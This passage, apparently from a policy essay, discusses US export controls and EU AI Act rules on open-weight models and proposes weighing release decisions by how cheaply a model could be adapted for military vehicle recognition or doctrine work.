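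American rules thus give developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. Commerce has claimed the power to cut off a model on a company's own servers, but if the company publishes the same weights, they may no longer be subject to export law. Whether Commerce could use a similar letter to stop publication beforehand is untested. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A licensing system might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing regime regardless.

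Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the US government had also not banned foreign open-weight models or put the companies accused of copying American models on an export blacklist, though there were limits on what the government could buy.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that converts a model for its own use therefore has no duties under the Act. The original developer usually does, because a general-purpose model is not exclusively military. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", in which case they must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for such models lists four risks that developers must always consider, and conventional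 targeting isn't among them. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

None of these American or European rules requires a developer to find out how cheaply someone could convert its model to conventional military work. For now, each developer decides for itself whether to test this and what to do with the result.

### What finding should change a release decision

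A low conversion cost does not by itself justify withholding a model. The doctrine assistant is the cheapest of the three conversions, at about $25,000, but it gives the weakest reason to withhold a model. Other public models can do the same work, and the user gets a reference tool whose mistakes a reader can often catch. Withholding the model would deprive civilians of research and local use without hindering the army.

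A developer should reconsider releasing a model when a test shows that it would make a harmful task affordable for someone who couldn't otherwise pay for it. For example, a small force that already flies a radar might have $50,000 to spend on recognising vehicles. With DINOv2, it would need 10,000 labelled images and about $125,000, even if it skipped testing. If a new vision model reached the same accuracy with 400 images, the images would cost $4,600 and the whole conversion about $15,000, which the force could afford.

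Before acting on that result, the developer should give the best public model the same training. If the public model also needs only 400 images, the force can already convert it, and withholding the new model would protect nobody. If it needs several thousand, releasing the new model would give the force an ability it doesn't already have. The developer then has to ask who is likely to use that ability and how much harm they would do. A force that skips testing could do more harm, because its model may mistake civilian vehicles for military ones.

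In this case, safeguards and licence terms wouldn't help, since the model can't refuse requests and the force would ignore the licence. The developer could instead offer the model through a service, with checks on customers and what they upload, or delay release until the civilian benefit outweighs the risk or other models are as capable. A service would still let flood mappers use the model, though it would cost them some money and give them less control. If the service also let them fine-tune the model on radar images, the developer would have to check those images for vehicles.

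A high cost estimate shouldn't settle the matter either. The assessor may have extended a curve too far, or the team may have tried only one method, and the cost will fall as simulators improve and people publish better techniques. If the estimates disagree about whether a dangerous user could afford the conversion, the developer should delay the release and collect another batch of labels, because published weights can't be recalled if the first estimate was wrong. At $11.50 an image, labeling 2,000 images would cost about $23,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

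A decision to withhold a model needs a review date. Once someone publishes another model that can be converted just as cheaply, withholding the first no longer raises the cost for a small military force, but it still denies civilian users the benefits of release.
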